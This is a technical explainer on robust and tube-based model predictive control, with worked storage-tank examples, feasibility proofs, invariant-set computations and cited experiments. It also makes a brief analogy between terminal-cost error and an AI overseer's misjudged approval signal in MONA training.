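# Robust and tube-based model predictive control under model and cost uncertainty, and safety margins for an uncertain overseer

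## How model predictive control works and where its errors come from

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method for controlling systems, such as chemical reactors or cars, that have to stay within limits. A computer uses a model of the system to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first one, measures the result and plans again. Engineers also call it receding-horizon control, because the end of the plan moves one step further into the future with each new plan.

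*Predictive Control for Linear and Hybrid Systems* (Morari, Borrelli and colleagues, 2019) begins its history of model predictive control (MPC) with a 1963 paper by A. I. Propoi. Industry took up the method in the 1970s. Jacques Richalet's group published a version for process plants in 1978, and Charles Cutler introduced another at Shell that succeeded in petrochemical plants. Until the mid-1990s, theorists put little effort into proving when such a controller keeps a system stable and within its limits. Workable methods for robust MPC, which handles models with bounded errors, followed in the 2000s.

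The main attraction of MPC is how it handles limits. A plant's best operating point is often close to a limit, such as a maximum pressure. A classical controller's formula does not include limits, so its operators choose a set point well away from them and lose some performance. MPC includes the limits in its optimisation and can run the plant much closer to them, but this also means that a small error in the model can do damage.

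### The loop and the planning problem

At each sampling time the controller goes through five steps, which Morari and colleagues write out as follows.

1. Measure the state x, the set of numbers (levels, temperatures, speeds) from which the model predicts what comes next.
2. Solve an optimisation problem for the best N actions.
3. If no sequence of actions meets the limits, stop: the problem is infeasible.
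4. Apply the first action.
5. Wait for the next sampling time and start again.

The loop stops if the optimization problem is infeasible, but a real valve needs a signal at every moment, so much of the theory is about keeping the problem feasible.

The optimisation problem is to choose actions u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimise

ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

subject to four conditions:

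- x(0) = x, so the plan starts from the measured state;
- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), where f is the nominal model, with every uncertain quantity fixed at its best estimate;
- x(k) lies in X and u(k) lies in U for k = 0, …, N−1, where X is the set of permitted states and U the set of permitted actions;
- x(N) lies in T.

The number N is the horizon. The stage cost ℓ is the cost of one step of the plan; it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The terminal cost F depends only on the plan's last state and represents all the cost after it. The plan must end in the terminal set T, which lies inside X. The value V(x) is the lowest total cost the optimiser can achieve from x.

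The problem engineers would like to solve has no last step, and so has infinitely many variables. They therefore solve it for only N steps, using F to approximate the cost after step N and T to approximate the limits that apply from then on.

### Why the end of the plan matters

Ignoring what happens beyond the horizon can make closed-loop control fail even with a perfect model. Morari and colleagues use an example with two state variables, which can be read as the position and speed of a cart. At each step, the speed is added to the position and the action is added to the speed. Position and speed must stay between −5 and 5, and the action between −0.5 and 0.5. The horizon is three steps, with no terminal set.

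If the cart starts at position −4 with speed 4, its next two positions are 0 and at most 4.5, so some plans meet every limit in the problem. One step later the cart is at position 0 with a speed of at least 3.5, even after full braking. Whatever the controller does next, the cart will reach 6.5 or beyond in two more steps. The planning problem at position 0 therefore has no solution, even though there was no disturbance and the model was exact.

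The standard cure starts from some simple controller κ that engineers already trust near the target. It need not be a good controller. They then choose T and F so that two conditions hold for every state x in T:

- **Invariance.** The action κ(x) is permitted, and the next state f(x, κ(x)) is again in T. Once inside, κ can therefore continue for ever without breaking a limit.
- **Descent.** F(f(x, κ(x))) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, κ(x)). Each step under κ lowers the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of that step.

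Summing the descent condition over all future steps shows that F(x) is at least the total cost of following κ from x. A terminal cost that meets the condition therefore never understates the best achievable cost of the tail, though it may overstate it.

These two conditions guarantee that the loop never stops. *Postface to “Model Predictive Control”* (Rawlings and Mayne, 2012) and the textbook it accompanies give the proof, which reuses the old plan, for nonlinear systems with limits on both state and action.

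Suppose the optimiser has found a plan from x with actions u(0), …, u(N−1) and states x(0), …, x(N). The controller applies u(0), and because the model is exact, the system arrives at x(1). Dropping u(0), keeping the other actions and adding κ(x(N)) at the end gives a plan from x(1) that satisfies all the constraints. Its earlier states and actions met the limits in the original plan, x(N) lies in T and hence in X, and by invariance the added action is permitted and leads back into T. So the new problem has at least one solution, and the same argument applies at every later step. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility.

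The shifted plan also bounds the new cost. Compared with the old plan, it saves the stage cost of the step just taken and the old terminal cost, and it pays for one step under κ and a new terminal cost:

V(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)) + [ℓ(x(N), κ(x(N))) + F(f(x(N), κ(x(N)))) − F(x(N))]

By the descent condition the square bracket is zero or negative. The optimiser may find something better than the shifted plan, and it cannot do worse, so

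V(x(1)) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)).

V therefore falls at each step by at least that step's stage cost. Since V cannot go below zero, the stage costs over all time have a finite sum, so they shrink to zero and the state approaches the target.

A control rule that converges can still send the state far from the target first. Rawlings and Mayne give an example, due to Andrew Teel, in which every starting state eventually converges to zero, but a state that starts at 1.99 goes to 398 on the way. Full stability excludes such excursions, and proving it also requires an upper bound on V that shrinks as the state nears the target. The terminal cost F provides this bound inside T, because V(x) ≤ F(x) there, and a further mild condition on V extends it outside T.

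### A tank with one number for its state

A storage tank is about the simplest system on which to see this. Let x be the level, measured from the middle of the tank, let u be what a pump adds or removes in one step, and let w be an inflow that nobody can predict:

x⁺ = x + u + w, with |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 0.5 and |w| ≤ 0.1.

Here x⁺ is the level one step later. The nominal model predicts that it will be x + u, and the disturbance w is the difference between that prediction and the actual x⁺.

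Set w to zero for the moment. Let the target be the middle of the tank and the stage cost x² + u². A usable κ is to remove half the deviation at each step, κ(x) = −x/2. It respects the pump's limit from any permitted level, so T can be the whole range from −1 to 1. The descent condition holds with F(x) = (5/3)x². (The usual recipe takes the controller that would be optimal without limits. It gives a sharper terminal cost, about 1.618x², but a smaller terminal set, |x| ≤ 0.809, because this controller pumps harder.)

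With a horizon of two steps and a start at the brim, x = 1, the numbers come out like this:

| Plan | Actions | Levels | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best plan from x = 1 | −0.500, −0.313 | 1 → 0.500 → 0.188 | 1.656 |
| Shifted plan from x = 0.5 | −0.313, −0.094 | 0.500 → 0.188 → 0.094 | 0.406 |
| Best plan from x = 0.5 | −0.310, −0.119 | 0.500 → 0.190 → 0.071 | 0.405 |

The first step has a cost of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. Subtracting this from the total of 1.656 leaves 0.406, the cost of the shifted plan. Replanning lowers that cost by about 0.001. The proof uses the shifted plan, but the controller never has to.

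Practitioners mostly leave out the terminal set. Morari and colleagues say this is because it takes specialised tools to compute, shrinks the range of states from which a plan exists, and is often unnecessary for a stable system with a long horizon. Practitioners usually lengthen the horizon instead and check stability by sampling starting states. This provides weaker evidence than a proof, though it seems to have been enough for many plants.

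### What one disturbance does to the plan

The disturbance now returns, and the owner wants the tank as full as possible. The stage cost becomes 1 − x, which is zero only when the tank is full. T is the single level x = 1, with F = 0 and κ = 0 there, so the pump does nothing once the tank is full. Both terminal conditions hold. The horizon is four steps, which is long enough for the pump to fill the tank from any permitted level.

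From x = 0.6 the best plan is to add 0.4 and then leave the pump off, so the planned levels are 0.6, 1, 1, 1, 1. The controller applies u = 0.4. If w = 0.1 at that step, the tank arrives at

0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.1

and overflows. The next planning problem begins with x(0) = 1.1, which is outside X, and no choice of actions can change a level that the controller has already measured. The problem has no solution and the loop stops. It does not take the worst disturbance to do this. A plan that touches the limit leaves no room at all, so w = 0.001 has the same effect.

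The shifted-plan proof fails at a single point. It assumed that the system arrives at x(1), and the system arrived at x(1) + w.

For this tank, the stop is partly an artefact. If the limits apply only to future levels, the pump can remove 0.1 and planning continues, although the tank has still overflowed. This fix works because the pump can bring the level back within the limits. It fails for a system that doubles its deviation at every step, x⁺ = 2x + u + w, with the same limits. At x = 0.5, the strongest permitted action, u = −0.5, just holds the state in place. One disturbance of 0.1 moves it to 0.6, which is well within |x| ≤ 1. From there, with no further disturbance, the strongest action gives 0.7, then 0.9, then 1.3, so any plan of three steps or more is infeasible. Even the most favourable disturbance, −0.1 at every step, would only keep the state at 0.6.

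The obvious fix for the tank is to aim for a level of 0.9. No single disturbance can then make it overflow, but the owner gives up a tenth of a unit of storage at every step, whether or not a disturbance occurs. Tube-based MPC applies this idea systematically by planning against stricter limits and using feedback to keep the real path inside a tube around the planned one.

### Three kinds of error

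The overflow came from a wrong prediction of the next level. Wrong numbers can also enter the planning problem in two other places, and a margin on the level doesn't protect against errors in either.

**Model error** is the difference between the state that f predicts and the state the system reaches. Its sources include unpredicted inflows, wrong parameters, dynamics that the model leaves out, and faulty measurements of the state. With good measurements, the controller can calculate this error, w, one step after acting by subtracting the predicted level from the measured one. A record of these differences gives engineers some basis for a bound like |w| ≤ 0.1, although the next disturbance may exceed it.

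**Stage-cost error** is a mistake in the function that scores each step within the plan. Suppose the owner wants the level at 0.3, but the engineer has written x² + u², which puts the target at 0. If the model is exact, every guarantee above still holds. The plans stay feasible, V falls at each step, and the level settles at 0 instead of 0.3. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the cost function with what the owner wants. More accurate measurements of the level won't reveal it, because the level matches the controller's target.

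**Terminal-cost error** is a wrong estimate of the cost incurred after the horizon. For example, with a one-step horizon, stage cost x² + u² and terminal cost F = (5/3)x², the pump removes 0.5 from a full tank. If F = 0 instead, the cheapest action is always to leave the pump off, because pumping adds to the cost and cannot change the cost of the current level. The tank then stays full forever, even though the model and the stage cost are correct, because only F accounted for the future level. This error is also slow to detect, because checking F requires waiting to see what happens after the horizon, which also depends on the controller's later actions. The loss from a given error in F, and how far a longer horizon reduces it, require a separate calculation.

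Terminal-cost error resembles a mistake by the overseer of an AI agent, the person, model or procedure that scores the agent's actions in training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which training optimises only the reward for the immediate step. Part of that reward is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Approval thus plays the role of F after a horizon of one step, and if the overseer misjudges what an action will lead to, the mistake directly affects which actions the training favours.

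## Keeping the real path inside a tube around the planned one

Tubes deal with model error, the kind that made the tank overflow. The basic method is for linear systems,

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w,

where engineers know the matrices A and B, and w always lies in a known, bounded set W. (W is also convex and contains zero in its interior.) They don't have to assume anything else about w, which may be random, constant or the worst possible choice at every step. They do assume that the controller can measure x exactly.

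### Splitting the state into plan and error

Let z be the planned state and v the planned action. The plan follows the nominal model, z⁺ = Az + Bv, and the error is e = x − z.

If the controller applied v alone, the error would follow e⁺ = Ae + w. In the tank, A = 1, so the error can grow by up to 0.1 per step. In the system that doubles its deviation at every step, the largest possible error grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and then 1.5, passing the limit of 1 at the fourth step.

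Tube-based MPC therefore adds an error feedback law, a fixed rule that pushes the real state back towards the planned one:

u = v + K(x − z).

Engineers choose the matrix K in advance. Subtracting the plan from the real system then gives

e⁺ = (Ax + Bv + BKe + w) − (Az + Bv) = (A + BK)e + w.

Neither z nor v appears in the result, so the error behaves in the same way whatever the plan is. Engineers can therefore work out every possible error once, before the plant starts running, and the optimiser can plan as if there were no disturbances, only with stricter limits. (With a nonlinear model z and v generally do not cancel, which makes tubes much harder to compute.)

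K has to make the matrix G = A + BK stable, meaning that the powers of G shrink to zero and old errors die out. For the tank, K = −0.5 does this. The pump then removes half of any error at each step, so e⁺ = 0.5e + w.

K is needed even though the controller reacts to disturbances by replanning at every step, because a plan of only fixed actions doesn't account for that replanning. Such a plan has to leave room for errors as if nothing would correct them. K puts a simple version of the later corrections into the prediction. Planning a complete rule for each future step, with an action for every state that might occur, would be better still, but Raković and Mayne (2005) point out in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* that finding such rules is usually prohibitively difficult.

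### How large the error can get

Suppose the error starts at zero. After one step it is w(0), after two it is Gw(0) + w(1), after three G²w(0) + Gw(1) + w(2), and so on. To describe all the values it can take, control theorists use the Minkowski sum of two sets, which contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other:

P ⊕ Q = {p + q : p in P, q in Q}.

The set of errors that can occur after i steps is then

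S(i) = W ⊕ GW ⊕ … ⊕ Gⁱ⁻¹W,

where GW is the set of all points Gw with w in W. For the tank, S(i) is a range centred on zero. Its half-width is the margin that the plan needs at that step.

| Steps ahead | Margin with K = −0.5 | Margin without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.1998 | 1.0 |

Without feedback, the margin uses up the whole range after ten steps, so a ten-step plan would have to end exactly at the middle of the tank, and an eleven-step plan would be impossible. With feedback, the margin never exceeds 0.2, however long the horizon.

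The range |e| ≤ 0.2 is a robust positively invariant set, which means that once the error is inside, no allowed disturbance can push it out. In symbols, S is such a set if GS ⊕ W lies inside S. For the tank, an error within this range has a size of at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 at the next step, so it stays in the range. No narrower range centred on zero is robust positively invariant.

The smallest such set is the limit of the S(i), the infinite sum

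S(∞) = W ⊕ GW ⊕ G²W ⊕ …

Engineers would like to use exactly this set, because a larger one makes the limits stricter than necessary. *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (Trodden, 2015) reports that the set can't be computed exactly except for special matrices. The tank is a special case because G is a single number. In two or more dimensions, each extra term of the sum can add new faces to the set, and the computation generally never ends.

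Rakovic, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set*, solved this with a finite computation that approximates the set from outside. The recipe, which *On Maximal Robustly Positively Invariant Sets* also uses, is to add up terms until the next one is small and then enlarge the sum slightly to make up for the terms left out. More exactly, engineers look for a number of steps r and a factor α < 1 such that GʳW lies inside αW. Because G is stable, such an r always exists. They then take

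S = S(r) / (1 − α).

This set is itself robustly invariant, which takes three lines to verify:

GS ⊕ W = (GW ⊕ … ⊕ GʳW) / (1 − α) ⊕ W

⊆ (GW ⊕ … ⊕ Gʳ⁻¹W ⊕ αW) / (1 − α) ⊕ W

= (GW ⊕ … ⊕ Gʳ⁻¹W ⊕ W) / (1 − α) = S.

The last line uses α/(1 − α) + 1 = 1/(1 − α). A larger r allows a smaller α, which brings S as close to S(∞) as the engineer likes but also gives S more faces. For the tank, r = 1 and α = 0.5 already give the exact answer, W/0.5.

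Trodden instead fixes the directions of the faces in advance. One linear program (an optimisation with a linear objective and linear limits, which computers solve quickly) then finds the smallest robustly invariant set with faces in those directions. If no such set exists, the program has no finite optimum. The result can be noticeably larger than S(∞), but it is quick enough to recompute while the plant is running. Neither shortcut puts safety at risk, because the guarantees hold for any robustly invariant set and a larger one only takes up more room.

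### Stricter limits for the plan

The real state is z + e. To keep it in X for every possible e, the plan has to stay in the Pontryagin difference

X ⊖ S = {z : z + e lies in X for every e in S}.

For the tank, this is the range from −1 to 1 with 0.2 taken off at each end. In general, a Minkowski sum does not undo this operation. Subtracting a disc of radius 0.2 from a square of side 2 leaves a square of side 1.6, and adding the disc back gives a square with rounded corners, slightly smaller than the original.

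The computation is simple when the limits are linear inequalities. A limit aᵀx ≤ b becomes aᵀz ≤ b − h, where h is the largest value of aᵀe over S. Engineers compute h for each limit before the plant starts, and the planning problem keeps the same form.

The feedback also uses part of the actuator's range, so the planned action has to stay in U ⊖ KS. In the tank, the pump's limit is 0.5 and an error of 0.2 requires a correction of 0.1, so the planned action must satisfy |v| ≤ 0.4.

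These margins can be several times the disturbance. In *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested their algorithm on a cart-like system whose state is its position and speed. The speed must not exceed 2, the action must stay between −1 and 1, and each component of the disturbance is at most 0.1. They computed the tube to within 0.0001 of the minimal set. With their feedback gain, K = −(0.62, 1.27), adding up the effects of past disturbances gives a speed error of up to about 0.25 and corrections to the action of up to about 0.28. The planned speed must therefore stay below about 1.75 and the planned action within about ±0.72.

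Larger disturbances use up proportionally more of the available range. Raković and Mayne give an example of a similar system with disturbances of up to 0.5 and upper limits of 1.85 and 2 on its two state variables. The matrices they report imply a tube of half-width 0.925 and 1.0, so the plan gets only half of each limit. The tank design works for any disturbance bound below 0.5, but at 0.5 the corrections would take the pump's whole range and the level margin would take the whole tank, leaving no room for the plan.

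### Two designs

Two classic designs turn these sets into a controller. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, let the margins grow along the horizon. Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005) use a tube of fixed size and let the optimiser choose where its centre starts. The table below follows the comparison of the two in *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (Sieber, Zanelli and colleagues, 2021) and adds the tank's numbers for a horizon of four steps.

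| | Growing margins | Fixed-size tube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on the plan at step i | z(i) in X ⊖ S(i), v(i) in U ⊖ KS(i) | z(i) in X ⊖ S, v(i) in U ⊖ KS |
| Start of the plan | z(0) = x | any z(0) with x in z(0) ⊕ S |
| Terminal set | R ⊖ S(N), where R is robustly invariant under u = Kx | T, invariant for the nominal model within the stricter limits |
| Tank: largest planned level | 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 | 0.8 at every step |
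| Tank: largest planned action | 0.5, 0.45, 0.425, 0.4125 | 0.4 at every step |

The growing margins are smaller because each covers only the disturbances that can have occurred by that step. But this design needs a terminal set R that withstands disturbances, with R inside X and KR inside U. Chisci, Falugi and Zappa (2002), in *Receding-Horizon Control of Constrained Uncertain Linear Systems with Disturbances*, compute the largest such set by elimination. They start with all states x in X for which Kx is a permitted action, remove those from which some disturbance leads outside the set, and repeat until no more states are removed. This ends after finitely many rounds if the tube fits inside the limits and the sets are bounded. In the tank, the rule u = −x/2 takes every permitted level to one of at most 0.6, so no states are removed. R is therefore the whole range, and the four-step plan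 has to end within |z| ≤ 0.8125.

The fixed-size tube needs only an ordinary terminal set, because its margin already covers every error that can occur. The optimiser also chooses the starting centre z(0). Engineers could instead let the plan run from the start without updating it, so that only K reacts to measurements. Choosing z(0) afresh is better, because the plan can then take advantage of a disturbance that pushes the state in a useful direction.

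With either design, the optimisation at each step is about as hard as in ordinary MPC. Checking every combination of extreme disturbances instead would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 predicted paths for a ten-step plan in the tank example, and far more for systems with more kinds of disturbance.

### Why the plan never runs out

A disturbance breaks the shifted-plan proof of recursive feasibility, and each design repairs it differently.

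With the fixed-size tube, the rest of the old plan remains valid at the next step despite the disturbance. Suppose there is a valid plan from x, so that e = x − z(0) lies in S. The controller applies u = v(0) + Ke, which is permitted because v(0) lies in U ⊖ KS. The next error is Ge + w, which lies in S because S is robustly invariant, so the new state is within the tube around z(1). The plan that starts at z(1), keeps the remaining actions and adds one step of the terminal controller therefore satisfies every condition of the new problem. Because z(0) always lies in X ⊖ S, the real state z(0) + e always lies in X.

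With growing margins the new plan must start exactly at the measured state, z(1) + w, so the old one no longer fits. The proof corrects it for what the feedback would do about w:

z′(i) = z(i+1) + Gⁱw, v′(i) = v(i+1) + KGⁱw.

The new plan follows the nominal model because (A + BK)Gⁱ = Gⁱ⁺¹. It also meets the limits. A state that was i + 1 steps ahead had the margin S(i+1) = S(i) ⊕ GⁱW. The correction Gⁱw uses at most the GⁱW part, leaving S(i), the margin required at step i of the new plan. In the tank, for example, the margin two steps ahead is 0.15. One step later, the disturbance has shifted that point by at most 0.05, so the required 0.1 remains. The same reasoning applies to the actions.

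The new plan still needs its last step. The old plan ended in R ⊖ S(N), so by the same argument z′(N−1) lies in R ⊖ S(N−1), which means that z′(N−1) + s lies in R for every possible error s at that step. The proof adds the action Kz′(N−1). From each point z′(N−1) + s, the rule u = Kx is permitted and leads back into R, whatever the new disturbance. The points reachable this way form exactly the set z′(N) ⊕ S(N), so z′(N) lies in R ⊖ S(N) and the new plan is complete. The real system also meets its limits, because the first action has zero margin and lies in U, and z(1) had the margin W, so z(1) + w lies in X.

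Both proofs assume a valid plan at the start and disturbances that stay in W. They don't cover disturbances outside W, though a single one may be harmless. With the fixed-size tube in the tank, a disturbance of 0.2 is harmless when the error is zero, because the error stays within 0.2. But at the upper edge of the tube, where the level is allowed to be 1.0, the feedback removes only 0.1, so the same disturbance makes the tank overflow.

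### The state converges to a set

When disturbances never stop, a tube controller can guarantee that the state converges to a set around the target. No controller can bring it to rest at a point, because the next disturbance always moves it.

For the fixed-size tube the argument is short. The cost depends only on the plan, and the shifted plan is the old one, so the optimal cost V still falls at each step by at least the stage cost of the step just taken:

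V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(z(0), v(0)).

The starting centre z(0) therefore converges to the target, here taken as zero, and the real state ends up within S of it. Raković and Mayne state the result as robust exponential stability of the set. If d(x, S) is the distance from x to the nearest point of S, there are constants c > 0 and γ < 1 such that

d(x(i), S) ≤ cγⁱ d(x(0), S)

for every i, every starting state with a valid plan and every allowed sequence of disturbances, provided that the set of such starting states is bounded. For a tank with its target in the middle, this means that the level approaches the band |x| ≤ 0.2. Inside the band the optimal plan is to stay at zero at no cost, so the controller reduces to u = Kx and the level moves about with the disturbances. The theorem doesn't say where in the band it will be.

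Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa prove convergence to the smallest robustly invariant set for growing margins. The later paper by Chisci, Falugi and Zappa shows one way to prove this. They write each planned action as v(i) = Kz(i) + c(i) and define the cost as the sum of the squared corrections c(i). The adapted plan in the feasibility proof has the corrections c(1), …, c(N−1), 0, so the optimal cost falls by at least the square of c(0) at each step. Because the cost cannot fall below zero, c(0) must shrink to zero. The dynamics therefore approach x⁺ = Gx + w, and the state converges to S(∞). If the disturbances stop, S(∞) shrinks to a point and the state converges to the target.

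### What the margin costs in the tank

Suppose the owner again wants the tank as full as possible and the level starts at 0.6. With growing margins, a horizon of four steps and the stage cost 1 − z, the best plan always goes to 0.9 at the next step if the pump can manage it. With the fixed-size tube, the plan sits at 0.8, its highest permitted level, and the feedback pulls the real level towards it. The table shows the real levels when no disturbance occurs and when the worst one, w = 0.1, occurs at every step.

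| Design and disturbance | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing margins, w = 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Growing margins, w = 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixed-size tube, w = 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.788 |
| Fixed-size tube, w = 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.975 |

The tank never overflows. On a calm day, growing margins leave 0.1 units of storage unused, the same as the rule of thumb of aiming for 0.9. The fixed-size tube leaves 0.2 units unused, mostly because K = −0.5 corrects deviations only weakly; K = −1 would narrow the tube to 0.1.

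So for a tank, this method does no better than the rule of thumb. It is more useful for the system that doubles its deviation, x⁺ = 2x + u + w, where the available action can't bring the state back from 0.6. With K = −1.5, the error again follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w and stays within ±0.2. Correcting it can take up to 0.3 units of the available action, which leaves |v| ≤ 0.2 for the plan. The planned state can then stay bounded only if |z| ≤ 0.2, which keeps the real state within ±0.4.

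No controller could guarantee a larger range, even though the system's nominal limit is 1. From 0.4, the strongest action and the worst disturbance lead to 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4, and from any higher state the worst disturbances eventually push the system past its limit. The tube therefore rules out only states that were never safe. It excludes them because it accounts for the limit on the action, which a margin on the state alone would have missed.

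### A measured price on a balancing robot

We have to test how much we lose by adding a margin on a more realistic system. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fici, Wahby and colleagues, 2026) compared three controllers for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, a small robot that balances on two wheels and falls over without control. The paper examined each controller's region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which it can bring the robot back upright.

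The simplest of the three was a linear quadratic regulator, a fixed linear feedback rule, with its output clipped at the motor's limit of 2.2 volts. The other two, ordinary MPC and MPC with growing margins, planned 20 steps ahead, each 0.01 seconds long, with limits on speed (0.5 m/s), tilt (0.75 radians) and tilt rate (5.5 radians per second). The margins allowed for a disturbance of up to 0.075 volts on the motor input, about 3.4% of the voltage limit.

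Instead of sets with flat faces, Fici and colleagues used ellipsoids, {e : eᵀPe ≤ δ²}, with one fixed matrix P and a size δ that grows along the horizon:

δ(0) = 0, δ(i+1) = 0.815 δ(i) + δ(1).

Here δ(1) bounds the effect of a single disturbance, and 0.815 is a contraction rate they chose. The size levels off at δ(1)/(1 − 0.815), about 5.4 times its value after one step, and is within 2% of that limit by the end of the horizon. Ellipsoids give a simple formula for the margin on a limit aᵀx ≤ b, δ√(aᵀP⁻¹a), but they fit flat limits badly. In an example by Chisci, Falugi and Zappa, the set of states from which control was guaranteed was significantly smaller with ellipsoids than with flat-faced sets.

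*Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design for the same robot, which used a fixed-size ellipsoidal tube and the same bound of 0.075 volts. The disturbance in that design was the difference between the action of a neural network and that of the MPC controller it replaces, rather than an external push. A tube can therefore also absorb errors in carrying out a control law, if someone can bound them.

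Fici and colleagues drew 5,000 starting states, with speeds up to 1 m/s and tilts and tilt rates up to 1.5 in either direction, and simulated each controller on the nonlinear model for 20 seconds. They counted a run as a success if it entered a small region around the upright position from which they had proved convergence. All three controllers succeeded from 2,924 of the states (58.48%), so the margin did not measurably reduce the number of recoverable states.

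This is encouraging, but several features of the experiment made any loss likely to be small. The disturbance bound was small. The limits on the state were soft, meaning the optimiser could break them for a penalty, so a stricter limit never left it without a plan. Many of the sampled states were already outside the limits. With growing margins, the first action has no margin, and the controller applies only that action, so all three controllers could use the full 2.2 volts whenever they needed it. The motor's strength, which was the same for all three, probably determined which states were recoverable. A fixed-size tube with hard limits might well have shown a loss.

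The comparison also measured only the margin's drawbacks. Fici and colleagues describe no disturbances in these simulations and did not count each controller's violations of the speed and tilt limits, which a margin should reduce. Their experiments on the physical robot used only the linear regulator, with voltage pulses of up to 1.4 volts, nearly nineteen times the bound in the tube design. The robot recovered while following a speed of 0.5 m/s and fell over at 1 m/s. Pulses of that size are outside W, so the tube's guarantee would not have applied even with the tightened controller.

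## Wrong model parameters and nonlinear dynamics

The tubes described so far guard against a disturbance whose bound stays the same whatever the controller does. The error from a wrong model parameter, however, depends on the controller's plan. If a pump delivers 10% more than the model predicts, the error is zero while the pump is off and largest when it runs at full power. The optimiser can therefore reduce the error by choosing a plan that runs the pump at lower power.

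### An error that scales with the plan

Take the tank again, without the unpredictable inflow, and suppose that any deviation from the middle grows or shrinks by itself by up to 10% per step:

x⁺ = (1 + δ)x + u, with |δ| ≤ 0.1.

The limits are |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.5 as before. The nominal model sets δ to zero, so z⁺ = z + v, and the feedback gain is again K = −0.5. Subtracting the plan from the real system gives

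e⁺ = (1 + δ)(z + e) + v − 0.5e − (z + v) = (0.5 + δ)e + δz.

With an outside disturbance, z cancelled at this point. Here it remains, multiplied by the unknown δ. If the tube radius s is a bound on |e|, the worst δ gives

s⁺ = 0.6s + 0.1|z|.

For a plan held at z = 0.2, the radius settles at 0.05, the solution of s = 0.6s + 0.02. The cruder method treats δx as an outside disturbance. Since |x| never exceeds 1, this disturbance is at most 0.1, and the old formula e⁺ = 0.5e + w requires a margin of 0.2 at every level, four times the radius at z = 0.2.

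The saving depends on where the plan is. Holding the level at z takes a margin of 0.25|z|, which reaches 0.2 at z = 0.8, so both methods allow the same highest level. The scaled tube is better for plans that stay away from the limits or head for the target, as in this example:

| Step | Planned level | Radius that scales with the plan | Radius for a fixed disturbance of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
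| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.088 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.188 |

If the plan then stays at zero, the scaled radius also shrinks to zero, so the real level converges to the target. With a fixed disturbance, the controller could only guarantee a band around the target.

With several states, the uncertain quantities are the matrices A and B. Engineers usually assume that the pair (A, B) lies in a known polytope, meaning that it is some weighted average of m known pairs (A₁, B₁), …, (Aₘ, Bₘ), the vertices. The tank has two vertices, 0.9 and 1.1. A model with p independent uncertain parameters, each in its own interval, can have 2ᵖ. If Â and B̂ are the estimates used for planning, the error follows

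e⁺ = (A + BK)e + (A − Â)z + (B − B̂)v + w.

A wrong parameter thus adds terms proportional to the plan, and it also changes the rate at which old errors die out.

For a given state and action, the next state under any model in the polytope is a weighted average of the next states under the m vertices. If the next states under the vertices all lie in a convex set, the next state under every other model in the polytope does too, so only m checks are needed.

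*Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) refines the cruder method. It combines (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u and the outside disturbance into one term, then bounds that term over the states the system could reach at each future step rather than over all permitted states. This gives smaller margins, but the calculation of reachable states allows for every permitted action, so a gentler plan doesn't shrink the margins.

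*Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues, 2022) lets the margin depend on the plan. The heavy computation is done before the plant starts, and produces coefficients that bound how strongly model errors can affect each limit. While the plant runs, the optimiser multiplies these coefficients by the sizes of the planned states and actions to get the margin. In simulations, the method took between a third and a twentieth of the computing time of an earlier tube method, and worked from a set of starting states about 4% larger by volume.

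### Tubes that change size and shape

If the uncertainty depends on the plan, it makes sense to let the optimiser choose the tube together with the plan. The main designs differ in how much of each cross-section they leave open:

| Tube | Fixed beforehand | Optimised at each sampling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rigid | Shape, size and K | Centre |
| Homothetic | Shape and usually K | Centre and a scale α ≥ 0 |
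| Elastic | Directions of the faces and usually K | Position of each face |
| Configuration-constrained | Directions of the faces and which of them meet at each corner | Position of each face and an action for each corner |

All four impose the same inclusions. The first cross-section must contain the measured state. Each later cross-section must contain every state the system can reach from the previous cross-section, under any model in the polytope and any allowed disturbance. Every cross-section must lie in X, the actions must lie in U, and the last cross-section must meet a terminal condition.

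The tank's recursion for s describes a homothetic tube, since an interval can only move and change its length. Homothetic and elastic tubes differ when there are two or more states. Suppose one cross-section is a box that allows an error of 0.1 in position and 0.1 in speed, and the next must allow 0.1 in position but 0.3 in speed. A homothetic tube has to triple both sides to keep the box's proportions, while an elastic tube can widen only the speed side. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) uses elastic tubes for uncertain parameters. It writes each cross-section as {x : Tx ≤ α}, where T is fixed and the optimiser chooses the vector α.

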